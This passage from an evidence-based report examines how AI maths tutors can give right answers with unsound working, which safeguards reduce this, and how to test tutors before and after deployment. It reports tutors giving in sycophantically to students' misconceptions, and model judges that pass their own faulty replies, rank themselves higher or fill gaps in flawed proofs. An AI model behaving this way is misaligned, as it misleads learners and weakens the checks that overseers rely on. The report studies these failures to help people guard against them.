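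A tutor may also give in when a student defends a wrong idea. For *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) used language models to generate material for dialogues about 360 misconceptions in six subjects. The student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back. She might use advanced jargon, claim that her notes support her, or ask the tutor not to tell her she's wrong. After the pushback, the tutor endorsed the misconception or made its correction less clear in 14.1% of 4,529 test dialogues.

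The two models tested had different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 gave way in 18.1% of dialogues with an emotional appeal and 16.8% of those that cited notes or a teacher, but only 7.7% of those with jargon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way most often to jargon (17.9%) and least often to emotional appeals (8.9%).

The overall rate may be an underestimate. GPT-5.2 and Claude also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 passed all 322 of its own replies that the researchers counted as giving way. The researchers settled the judges' disagreements themselves, then rechecked 98 replies that both judges had passed and overturned 10 of them. If the same share of all the replies that both judges passed were faulty, the tutors gave way in about 23% of dialogues. That estimate depends on a small sample and on the researchers' view of when a gentle reply counts as giving way.

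It is reasonable for a tutor to defer to a student sometimes. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that a course may use its own conventions and that blunt correction can discourage a student. They object only when the tutor fails to correct a misconception that it should have corrected. Their dialogues don't show whether students still believe the misconception afterwards.

A student with a right answer can point out that it matches the book, which is a better argument than any in these tests. None of these studies measured how often a tutor gives way to that argument. The tutor could agree that −3 is correct for (−8) − (−5), then ask her to try (−5) − (−8) with her rule and again on a number line.

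## Which safeguards reduce the risk?

For exercises a school sets in advance, the most promising safeguard is to give the tutor a full solution that a person has checked, because the model then has to generate less of the reasoning itself. For any other question, the tutor's steps need to be checked. Many checks only test whether each line is true, so they can miss a faulty rule that happens to produce true lines. The evidence for every safeguard is indirect, because trials have measured test scores or counted errors of all kinds, but none counted how many right answers with faulty reasoning a safeguard kept from students.

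### Giving the tutor a checked solution

An answer key that contains only the final answer leaves the tutor to supply the steps. The tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* was given an explanation as well as the answer. In this November 2026 experiment, 400 American adults practised writing equations for fences, such as one around a yard with a 10-foot gate. A program marked each equation by testing whether it was equivalent to the correct one. For 99 participants, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then acted as the tutor. It asked guiding questions after a wrong equation and used the stored explanation to say why a correct one was right.

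These participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) with the tutor's help. On harder versions of the practised problems, they scored 9 percentage points higher than people who had only read explanations (p = .048). They did no better on other types of problem, and their practice took 13.3 minutes instead of about 7. The model cost about 12 cents per person. No human reviewed its messages, and the paper doesn't report how many errors they contained. The experiment therefore shows that this arrangement can teach, but not how often the tutor's working was sound.

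The same experiment suggests that a tutor may not need to write many explanations of its own. One group read only a stored explanation after each problem, while another also read two or three sentences from the model about their mistake. The extra sentences made no detectable difference to test scores. Gemini had also written the stored explanations, but there were only three, so a person could check all of them before any student saw them. The researchers suggest a mixed design, in which stored questions address common mistakes and the model responds only when needed.

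Other trials tested whole tutors, so they can't show how much checked solutions contribute. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two tutors based on GPT-4 with ordinary textbooks and notes. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part, over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Once students lost access to it, they scored 17% lower than those who had never had it, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the trial.

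The second tutor's hints and other safeguards removed most of the harm. But *Turning Errors into Successes* points out that this tutor's students learned no more than those with textbooks. Bastani and colleagues think students used the unrestricted tutor as a crutch, which is a different danger from faulty reasoning by the tutor.

Kestin and colleagues (2025) had a more positive result in a randomised trial in a Harvard physics course. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* reports that students in the trial learned more in less time from an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. The groups differed in many ways besides the soundness of the explanations, so this result doesn't show whether sound explanations caused the gain.

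### Checking the steps automatically

The simplest check is to redo the arithmetic. In the engineering study described earlier, this check found 43% of the wrong steps experts had marked, but none of the 60 rules the researchers had deliberately misstated.

Algebra software can also compare each line with the one before. If a tutor goes from x² = 5x to x = 5, the software can solve both equations and report that x = 0 is missing from the second. But it would accept 16/64 = 1/4 however the tutor got there, because the two fractions are equal. It would also accept the unsound step from (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4 to "x + 3 = 4 or 2 − x = 4", because both lines have the solutions 1 and −2.

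To catch these faults, a program would have to identify the rule behind the step and try it with other numbers. Changing the 4 to a 6 shows that the bracket rule fails, and trying 13/39 shows that the cancelling does too. The algebra supports this check, but none of the studies tested it on a tutor's explanations.

How well the software catches errors also depends on what it compares. Yin (2026) points out in *Grading the Graders* that substituting an answer into an equation can confirm that answer but can't reveal one the model missed. For example, substituting x = 5 into x² = 5x confirms that solution but doesn't reveal the other, x = 0. Yin also describes a checker that passed all 42 of its own tests but failed in use because the model it was checking gave it the wrong sub-problems. A tutor's checker should therefore start from the student's original question, not from the model's version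 of it. Yin's paper is mainly conceptual, and its checks did not make the model more accurate in mathematics.

A rule-based tutor avoids much of this difficulty because it produces steps only from rules that people have written, but building one takes a lot of work. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) cites estimates of 200 to 300 hours of work for each hour of lessons, or 50 to 100 with specialised software. A school could use a rule-based tutor for the steps in common topics and a language model for the conversation around them, although the model could still misdescribe a step.

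#### Asking the model several times

Pardos and Bhandari tested repeated sampling, in which a model solves a problem several times and the tutor uses the most common answer. An early version of ChatGPT wrote explanations for 75 algebra and statistics problems, and 32% failed a quality check. With ten attempts at each problem, the error rate fell to between 0% and 2% in algebra and to 13% in statistics. Choosing the most common answer can't help when a model makes the same mistake most of the time, which may be why more errors remained in statistics.

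Every failed explanation in that sample had a wrong answer as well as wrong steps, so the results don't show whether voting helps when a bad method gives the right answer. There is good reason to think it doesn't. Suppose eight of ten attempts to simplify 16/64 give 1/4, but two of those eight do it by crossing out the 6s. The vote correctly selects 1/4, but a tutor that then shows one of the eight solutions at random has a one in four chance of showing the bad method.

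#### Asking a second model

A second model can check the steps themselves. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. The smaller models were less consistent when asked about the same proof three times.

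When models missed an error, they often repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or supplied a justification that the proof lacked. The second failure is a particular problem for tutoring. If a tutor divides by x without saying that x can't be zero, a checker may fill in that condition and pass the solution, even though the student won't see the condition stated.

Naik and colleagues found a set of instructions that made use of this weakness by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was substantial. Stricter instructions are not always better. With one step-by-step prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. The best method for the smaller models collected 12 verdicts, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. This raised balanced accuracy by up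 to 9.1 points but required 12 calls to the model for each proof.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 right-answer solutions from a tutor have unsound working, and such a checker judges both sound and unsound solutions correctly 87.7% of the time. It would stop roughly 18 of the 20 unsound solutions, along with about 120 sound ones. About 0.3% of the solutions that got through would have unsound working, down from 2% without the checker.

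Seven false alarms for every error caught matter less here than when a tutor judges a student's work, because a false alarm only makes the tutor redo its own draft. But the estimate may be too optimistic, since the best judge in the engineering study recognised only 22 of 60 misstated rules. At that rate, the share would fall only to about 1.4%. Two models may also make the same mistakes, particularly if they learned from similar text.

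#### Formal proof

The strictest checks use a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its formal rules. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines Lean with several language models. One solves the problem in ordinary language, another translates the problem and answer into a formal statement, and another writes a proof for Lean to check. The system got every answer right on three recent sets of competition problems.

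Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. For x² = 5x, a bad translation might read "if x is not 0, then x is 5". Lean would accept a proof of this true statement, although x = 0 also solves the original equation. Leang and colleagues therefore used a model to check each translation. In a test on 30 problems, Lean certified 19 answers with this check, all of them correct, and 11 without it, 5 of them wrong.

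An even more important gap for students is that Lean checks the formal proof, while they read an explanation in ordinary language. Leang and colleagues found that the two did not always match, and they added another model to compare them. Lean's certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the working on a student's screen is sound. The process can also take many rounds of correction, which suits a bank of stored exercises better than a live conversation.

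### Having a person approve the messages

A teacher can review an AI tutor's messages before students see them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of this approach by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Seventeen experienced tutors supervised LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching, and could approve, edit or replace each message. The model also had a verified explanation of the correct answer and of the student's likely misconception.

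The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those with edits of only one or two characters. The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. But the tutors looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had edited. The review would have missed any plausible mistake that a tutor had approved, so the true error rate could be higher. The messages were also mostly single short questions or hints, which leave less room for unsound steps than a full solution does.

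The reasons for the edits show a conflict between keeping pupils interested and checking that they understand. The most common reason, at 44.3%, was the pace of the conversation, and tutors typically made these edits to let a pupil move on after finding the right answer. In one case, LearnLM's draft asked a pupil to explain why their answer was correct, and the tutor replaced the question with an explanation. This may have prevented frustration, but it also removed a chance to check the pupil's reasoning.

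Pupils helped by the supervised AI tutor got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the supervised AI was probably at least as good. This is evidence for the whole arrangement, including the verified explanations and expert supervisors, not for the model working alone.

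The trial has no reliable measure of cost, because tutors switched between supervising and teaching in the same lessons. Fourteen of the 17 tutors said the most useful feature was being able to help several pupils at once. That would reduce the cost per pupil, but a tutor following several conversations has less time to check each step.

Pardos and Bhandari timed their checks, which took an average of 37.6 seconds per explanation. The typical explanation had 355 words, so the checker covered well over 500 words a minute, faster than most people read. That is probably enough time to spot a wrong answer but not to test every step. The mathematicians who graded olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues spent about 16 minutes per step.

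Checking stored solutions takes much less time than checking live messages. Even at five minutes each, a teacher could check 1,000 solutions in about 83 hours, and every later student would benefit. With live messages, the teacher would have to check new ones in every conversation.

### Making errors easier to notice

Changing the tutor's replies can also help students catch errors themselves. Li and colleagues tested two such changes in their 2026 follow-up to the statistics chatbot study. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic, though learners didn't consult other sources more often. This result makes sense, because students have fewer lines to compare and there is less text around a bad step. But leaving out steps could create unexplained jumps, so it is better to cut repetition and praise, or show one step at a time.

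The other change was to make the chatbot express uncertainty in every reply. Learners accepted fewer of its wrong replies, but the effects on learning were mixed. When every reply carries a warning, students can't use the warnings to decide which replies to doubt. Li and colleagues suggest making the signal more credible. For example, a tutor could show a warning only when one of its step checks fails or two attempts use conflicting rules, although they did not test this. Their study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain some of the results.

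### Teaching in ways that expose a bad rule

Teachers can ask students to try a problem before they see any help. Students who have written down their own method can compare it with the tutor's. The fence experiment required everyone to make an attempt first, so it can't show how much this helped, but it does show that a tutor can work well when students try the problem first.

When help is optional, students often don't use it. *Turning Errors into Successes* cites a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made errors.

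The tutor can also explain how its method differs from a wrong one the student is likely to use. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with 628 people who had to recommend physical exercises. Some read ordinary reasons for the AI's choice, while others read how it differed from the choice a person would probably make. The second group became better at making the decisions without the AI. When people chose first and the AI then compared its choice with theirs, they learned about as much but felt less competent and less independent.

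When simplifying 16/64, a tutor could explain why it divides the numerator and denominator by 16 instead of crossing out the 6s. This might protect a student from a misconception she already has, but the explanation could be wrong, so it needs the same checks as the rest of the working.

Students can also explain a step back to the tutor and then try the method on a second problem. A teacher should choose a problem on which common wrong rules give wrong answers, as with the subtraction questions discussed earlier. Research on erroneous examples supports asking students to explain and compare steps, but none of these trials tested whether this routine reveals an AI tutor's faulty reasoning.

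#### Learning after mistakes

The largest of these trials examined what happens after a pupil gets a problem wrong. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee who used a mathematics program with videos and exercises. They randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor inside the program. They also randomly required some to get three questions right in a row before moving on.

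Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly, but they were more likely to answer correctly on the next attempt after a mistake. The three-in-a-row rule alone produced no clear benefit a week later. Among pupils who had to follow that rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher than those without it on a question about the first skill they had practised, though the difference was only marginally significant. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, the pupils used the program for one 50-minute session, and the advantage did not extend to harder problems.

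This trial did not test faulty reasoning, either in the tutor's explanations or behind pupils' right answers. Its tutor was most useful after a wrong answer, which a pupil whose faulty rule happens to work may not give. For example, the faulty rule for subtracting negative numbers gives the correct answer, −3, for (−8) − (−5). On a worksheet that always puts the larger digit first, a pupil using this rule would immediately get three right answers in a row and move on.

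With randomly ordered digits, the rule works about half the time. If nobody corrected her, the pupil would still get three right answers in a row after an average of 14 questions (2 + 4 + 8). If the questions alternated between the two orders, she would never get two in a row. A mastery requirement therefore protects students from a bad rule only if the rule fails often enough on the questions they are given.

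#### When to introduce the tutor

Teaching the basics before introducing the tutor should help students notice its errors, since students who know more tend to be better at this. But waiting delays help for the students who need it most. All 400 adults in the fence experiment had failed a basic question at the start, and the tutor still helped them. Those with the lowest starting scores also had the largest drop in how draining and effortful they found the session. None of these trials compared introducing a tutor early with introducing it late. A reasonable compromise is to give beginners only checked solutions and stored hints, and allow open-ended questions once they know the main rules.

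| Safeguard | Faults it can catch | What can still get through | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone in the prompt | Wrong final answers | Steps made to fit the answer | None that it improves the steps |
| Full checked solution in the prompt | Invented steps on set exercises | Faults in replies to follow-up questions | Limited: trials show learning, without counting unsound working |
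| Recomputing arithmetic | Calculation slips | Misstated rules | Good for slips, from comparison with experts |
| Algebra software | False lines and lost solutions | Bad rules that produce true lines | Follows from the mathematics; little testing in tutors |
| Rule-based tutor | Steps outside its written rules | Errors in the rules themselves | Follows from the design; covers few topics |
| Repeated sampling | Occasional wrong answers | Bad routes to the right answer | Moderate for answers, from an old model; none for working |
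| Second model | Some faults of every kind | Gaps that the checker fills in | Moderate for olympiad proofs; untested in these tutoring trials |
| Formal proof | Invalid steps in the formal proof | A mistranslated question or a faulty explanation | Good for formal proofs; weak for explanations |
| Human approval | Faults the reviewer notices | Plausible errors, especially under time pressure | Moderate: one school trial, which looked for errors only in edited drafts |
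| Shorter replies | Faulty logic, if the student notices it | Steps left out to save space | Limited: one quasi-experiment |
| Constant warnings | Any error a wary student rejects | Errors she accepts anyway | Limited, with mixed effects on learning |
| Attempting the problem first | Differences from the student's own method | Mistakes she shares with the tutor | Indirect |
| Second problem chosen to break a rule | Wrong rules the teacher expects | Wrong rules nobody anticipated | Indirect; untested against tutors' errors |
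| Basics before the tutor | Breaches of rules the student knows | Faults in newer material | Indirect |

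## How should a tutor be tested before and after deployment?

Before a tutor goes live, people who know the subject should read a few hundred of its dialogues in full and count the serious errors in its working. A school system or company also needs to give the tutor the same problems several times, to see whether it is right every time, and to test students on new problems without the tutor. Current tutoring benchmarks can't replace these tests, because they mostly score single replies and don't report how often right answers come with faulty working. The official standards for England call for testing but set no limit on faulty explanations.

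### What to measure

A program can mark final answers for thousands of problems with little human effort. The marking also identifies the dialogues with right answers, where students have the least reason to doubt the tutor's working.

People then have to read the tutor's working in whole dialogues, since a tutor may give a sound hint and then a bad reason when the student asks why it works. Dialogues from a pilot with real students are best, because benchmark conversations can differ from those in real use. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) examines this mismatch. If staff play the students instead, some should reach the right answer by a wrong method, ask probing questions or argue with a correction, because earlier studies found tutors making mistakes in all of these situations.

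Two readers should mark every step separately, and a third should settle disagreements. They should agree beforehand on what counts as a serious error. A workable definition is a step that would lead a student to wrong answers on similar problems. Dividing by x without mentioning that x could be zero would count, but a slip in the fourth decimal place wouldn't. To estimate how many faults the readers miss, the organisers should hide some dialogues with known faults among the rest. If the readers find 14 of 20 planted faults, they are probably catching about 70% of the real ones, provided the real ones are no harder to spot.

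Testers measure consistency by giving the tutor the same problem several times, along with close variants. If a tutor uses a bad method on one in five tries at a problem, testers have an 80% chance of missing the fault with one try, but only an 11% chance with ten (0.8¹⁰). Even very accurate models need this check. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most accurate model in the engineering study by Gull and colleagues, solved all 15 versions for only 90% of the problem templates.

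Students should also take a transfer test a few weeks after using the tutor. The testers can compare them with students randomly assigned to something else, such as stored worked solutions. Some questions should expose bad rules that students are likely to have learned, as in the experiment proposed earlier. If scores vary as much as they did in the buildings experiment, the testers will need about 360 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and more if the school assigns whole classes instead of individual students.

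Testing a tutor requires both a transfer test and a reading of its dialogues. If 1% of students learn a bad rule and each loses 50 points, the average on the transfer test falls by only half a point, which an ordinary trial would not detect. The transfer test is still needed because a tutor could reason soundly throughout and teach very little. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, acknowledge that they evaluated the tutors' replies rather than student learning, and note that most current research on such tutors does the same.

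### What 300 clean dialogues can prove

Suppose the readers find no serious error in 300 dialogues. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. For n clean dialogues, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean dialogues.

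A test that allows no serious errors will often fail good tutors. A tutor that makes a serious error in only 0.2% of dialogues would fail a 300-dialogue test 45% of the time. A larger test can allow a few errors and give the same assurance.

| Serious errors allowed | Dialogues needed to rule out a 1% rate | Chance that a tutor with a 0.2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
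| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

In every row, a tutor with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing. The testers have to choose the row before they start reading. If they read 299 dialogues, find an error and then carry on to 473, a bad tutor has a second chance to pass, and the test no longer gives 95% confidence.

These figures hold only if the dialogues are a random sample of those students will have. A test using only tidy textbook questions wouldn't support any claim about photographed homework. The limit also applies only to the overall rate. If 30 of the 300 dialogues are about geometry, a clean result rules out only rates above about 9.5% for geometry.

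The dialogues must also be independent, but errors often cluster by type of problem. In an extreme case, the 300 dialogues are 20 versions each of 15 problems, and the tutor always gets all 20 versions of a problem right or all 20 wrong. The test then gives only 15 independent results, so finding no errors rules out only error rates above 18%. Repeated tries at one problem can check consistency, but they shouldn't count towards the 300.

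The calculation also assumes that readers catch every serious error. If they catch 70%, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

### Estimating errors from a checker's flags

Reading is expensive, so a company may want an automatic checker to look at far more dialogues. The share of steps it flags isn't the error rate, because some flags are false alarms and some errors get no flag. Suppose a checker flags 10% of steps, 70% of its flags are real errors (its precision), and it finds 36% of all the real errors (its recall). In 1,000 steps it raises 100 flags, of which 70 are real. Those 70 are 36% of the total, so there are about 194 errors, and the rate is about 19%:

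0.10 × 0.70 / 0.36 ≈ 0.19.

The 36% is the recall that Gull and colleagues measured for their two checks on right answers. The other two figures are illustrative, and the estimate depends heavily on them. In the engineering study, about 90% of the arithmetic flags identified real errors, but only 7 of 15 flags did when a model judged the steps of right answers. Replacing the 70% with these figures would change the estimate to 25% or 13%, respectively.

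The formula assumes that the checker performs as well on this tutor as it did in the setting where it was tested. This assumption can be badly wrong if the kind of error changes. For example, if a new version of the tutor began misstating rules, which the arithmetic check can't detect, the number of flags might not increase at all.

It is safer to have people read a random sample of the steps that the checker passed, as well as some that it flagged. If they find that 70% of flagged steps and 13.8% of the others are wrong, the error rate is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.138, which is again about 19%. This method doesn't need a recall figure from another study. The result is still a rate per step and includes trivial slips, so it can't be compared directly with the 1% limit on dialogues with a serious error.

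### What tutoring benchmarks score

Companies often quote benchmark scores, but most of these don't measure whether a tutor's reasoning is sound. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests problem solving by comparing the model's final number with the correct one, so a model that reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s would get full marks. Other tasks test whether the model can tell that a student's solution is wrong and find the first mistake. To score teaching, a small model trained on examples of good and bad tutoring compares the tutor's reply with a real teacher's. It rates hints and questions above giving away the answer.

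A high teaching score is weak evidence of mathematical ability. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, solved 60% of the problems and LearnLM 1.5 Pro solved 94%, but the scoring model rated each one's replies above the teachers' 64% of the time. LearnLM's teaching score was much higher only in longer dialogues. Both models are old, but the scoring method would have the same weakness with new ones. Macina and colleagues present the benchmark as a quick way to choose models, not as a replacement for studies of learning.

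*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, a set of 192 conversations that each end with a student's mistake or confusion. People rated 1,596 possible tutor replies on eight qualities, such as whether the tutor found the mistake, gave correct and relevant guidance, and sounded encouraging. A reply with an unsound hint should lose marks for guidance, but the raters didn't check each step separately. The benchmark also isn't designed to test how a tutor responds to a student who is right for the wrong reason, because every conversation ends with a mistake or confusion.

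*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build automatic markers for four of these qualities, using the labels "yes", "to some extent" and "no". Under a marking guide in one competitor's paper, *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025), guidance that is "fully or partially incorrect or incomplete" gets "to some extent". The competition's more lenient scores merged that label with "yes", so under that guide a wrong explanation and a right one would fall into the same category. The main ranking was unaffected because it kept the three labels separate, but a buyer should ask which kind of score a company is quoting.

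*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) covers longer explanations. It has 1,490 examples at high-school and Advanced Placement level, in which a tutor has to explain something, give feedback on work or offer a hint. According to Scale's research site, Scale Labs, 56% of the examples include images, such as handwritten work. The examples have 15,220 marking criteria in total, about ten each, on matters such as correctness, tone and personalisation. An unsound step loses marks only if a criterion covers it. If the criteria carried equal weight, a reply with one bad step could still score about 90%.

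In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues score accuracy separately from a tutor's other qualities. Two experts judged 249 replies that CodeHelp, a programming tutor, gave to students in a C++ course in 2024. They marked the guidance as accurate in 88% to 89% of replies, but agreed that the tutor had recognised the student's mistake in only 51% to 53%. Partly accurate guidance counted as a fail, which is right for a test of soundness.

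The framework then adjusts for strict markers and difficult criteria. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a reply passes a criterion are

θ − b − s,

where θ is the quality of the reply, b is the difficulty of the criterion and s is the strictness of the marker. This makes comparisons fairer when different people mark different replies. But θ combines all five criteria, so a reply that diagnoses the mistake well can get a respectable score despite inaccurate guidance. For soundness, a school would need the accuracy marks separately.

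Petukhova and colleagues avoid this problem by checking each reply for factual errors first and scoring the teaching only if the reply passes, so a friendly tone can't make up for a false statement. In their study, GPT-5 did the checking, including for its own replies. School systems should follow the same order but have people check the steps.

### How far to trust a model as a judge

A tutor's ranking can depend on the judge. Petukhova and colleagues used GPT-5 and a much smaller specialised model to judge whether tutors' replies made clear what the student should do next. GPT-5 approved 76% of its own replies, while the small model approved 20% of the same ones. When the researchers compared GPT-5 with a tutor they had trained, GPT-5 usually ranked itself higher, but the small model more often ranked the trained tutor higher. People preferred the trained tutor in only 54% of comparisons.

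*CSTutorBench* (2026) reports that small models were far too lenient when marking tutors for block-based programming. The researchers switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed better with human markers, and then revised its instructions through four versions. Macina and colleagues asked general models to choose between an expert teacher's reply and a novice's. The models were right less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model the team trained for this task reached 84%.

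These studies mostly tested judgements of teaching style. The evidence that model judges can spot unsound steps is weaker. Gull and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a panel of judges. Excluding solutions by an old Llama model, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it ruled on. Most of these errors were probably small, but a school couldn't certify a tutor on such verdicts. The paper also cites research in which model judges without a correct reference agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. A judge should therefore get a checked solution, and people should use its flags to choose extra dialogues to read.

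### What official rules require

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, apply to England and are mainly for developers and suppliers. They call for testing with a realistic range of users, testing of each new version before release, and evidence for any claims. Products should "consistently perform as intended", keep logs and have a formal complaints process. Products shouldn't flatter users or show "unjustified confidence".

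All of this would help control faulty explanations, but the standards set no maximum error rate and don't require anyone to check whether each step of an explanation is sound. The testing clauses concern safety compliance, which a supplier could reasonably take to mean filtering harmful content. The standards also don't require suppliers to find students who received a faulty explanation and correct the error.

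Under one of the rules, products should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. Testers therefore have to follow a dialogue to the end, because the faulty step may appear only in the last message.

A member of the UK Parliament asked whether the government had assessed how incorrect information in AI tutoring affects attainment. In March 2026, the minister replied by pointing to the updated standards, trials of AI tutoring and other programmes (Parallel Parliament, *Education*, 2026). The Department for Education also trains school staff to check AI output through *Interacting with generative AI in education* (2025).

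The EU AI Act treats AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results are used to steer what a student learns next. A tutor that chooses exercises based on a pupil's results would probably qualify, but one that only answers questions might not. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. The Act sets no accuracy figure and has no specific rule on whether worked steps are sound. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a buyer should confirm which date is in force.

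Under US federal guidance from July 2025, schools can spend grant money on AI tutoring, and educators should stay in charge. The guidance does not set an acceptable error rate for the tutors' explanations.

### What standard is fair?

Teachers, human tutors and textbooks make mistakes too, and many students who use an AI tutor late at night have nobody else to ask. Holding AI tutors to a standard that no human could meet would deprive those students of help to avoid a rare fault.

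A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose a sound dialogue improves a student's later results by g, an unsound one worsens them by h, and a share q of dialogues are unsound. On average, the tutor is better than no help as long as

h/g < (1 − q)/q.

If 1% of dialogues are unsound, the tutor would do more harm than good only if an unsound dialogue did over 99 times as much harm as a sound one does good. If 20% are unsound, the threshold falls to four times. In the physics experiment described earlier, students benefited from the AI even though almost a fifth of its conversations contained a definite error.

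The argument has limits. The harm can be large when errors are frequent, as in the statistics chatbot study. Schools are also often choosing between two tutors, or between a tutor and a bank of checked solutions, and knowing that a tutor is better than nothing isn't enough to make that choice. Average results also hide the harm to a student who learned a bad rule.

A teacher's mistake reaches one class, while an AI tutor's can reach every school that uses it. Scale alone doesn't make the tutor worse per student, because a thousand teachers who each get 1% of explanations wrong produce as many faulty explanations as one tutor with the same error rate and their combined workload. But teachers make different mistakes, so a pupil's next teacher will probably not repeat the last one's, while the same AI tutor may repeat a fault with next year's pupils. However, a company can search its logs for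 a fault, fix it everywhere at once and find the students who saw it. This is an advantage over teachers only if the company does so.

A fair comparison between AI and human tutors needs a human error rate, but none of the studies of AI tutors described earlier measured how often human tutors give right answers with unsound working. Testers could measure this by mixing transcripts from human tutors into the dialogues without telling readers which are which. Kochmar and colleagues did something similar when they included replies from expert and novice tutors among those they labelled. If human tutors made serious errors in 3% of dialogues, a 1% limit for an AI tutor would be hard to defend where the choice is between the two.

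### A minimum standard

Until someone measures the human rate, a school system has to choose a limit by judgement. The table gives one possible set of limits, based on a judgement of how well the students in each setting could recover from a bad explanation. The last column is calculated.

| Setting | Dialogues to read, with no serious error | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher approves every message | 100 | Above 3% |
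| Adults or university students who can ask staff | 150 | Above 2% |
| Secondary pupils whose teacher reads a sample | 300 | Above 1% |
| Young children, or beginners working alone | 600 | Above 0.5% |

Larger tests that allow a few errors would work equally well. The tutor should pass separately in each subject, and again with photographed diagrams if students can upload them. Some subjects need the strictest row whatever the students' age. For example, nursing students are adults, but one who learns a faulty rule for calculating doses could hurt a patient.

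If two people each read every dialogue, at ten minutes per dialogue, they would need 100 hours in total for 300 dialogues and 200 hours for 600. That is too much for one school but not for a supplier or a large school system, which should publish the results and a sample of the dialogues. A school could still read 30 of its own. Finding no faults in them would rule out only fault rates above about 9.5%, but the reading may reveal that the tutor handles the local syllabus badly.

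These tests can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs in one dialogue in 1,000, a 300-dialogue test has a 74% chance of missing it, and about 100 students a week would then encounter it in a service with 100,000 weekly dialogues. Reviewers therefore need to keep reading dialogues after release. A random sample of 50 dialogues a week has a 92% chance of including at least one serious error if the error rate jumps to 5%, but only a 39% chance if it is 1%, so reviewers need to combine the results over several weeks.

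Students and teachers should have a button for reporting errors, and a person who knows the subject should answer the reports. A lack of reports doesn't show that the tutor is accurate, though, since learners rarely reported the statistics chatbot's errors.

When the company confirms a reported fault, it should search its logs for the same fault and contact the students who saw it, through their school if they are children. The message should admit the mistake, teach the right method and include a problem on which the bad rule fails. If the rule was to cross out matching digits, 13/39 would work, because crossing out the 3s gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. Teachers should get the same message, since they may see the bad rule in homework.

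Test results apply only to the version tested. A new model, new instructions or a change to the reasoning setting can all alter the tutor's working, even if the product keeps its name. The supplier should repeat the full test after a change of model. After a smaller change, it could rerun the problems that caused trouble before, add at least 100 new dialogues, and do the full test if any serious error appears. The figure of 100 is again a judgement. The new dialogues matter because developers may have fixed the old problems one by one without fixing the fault that caused them.
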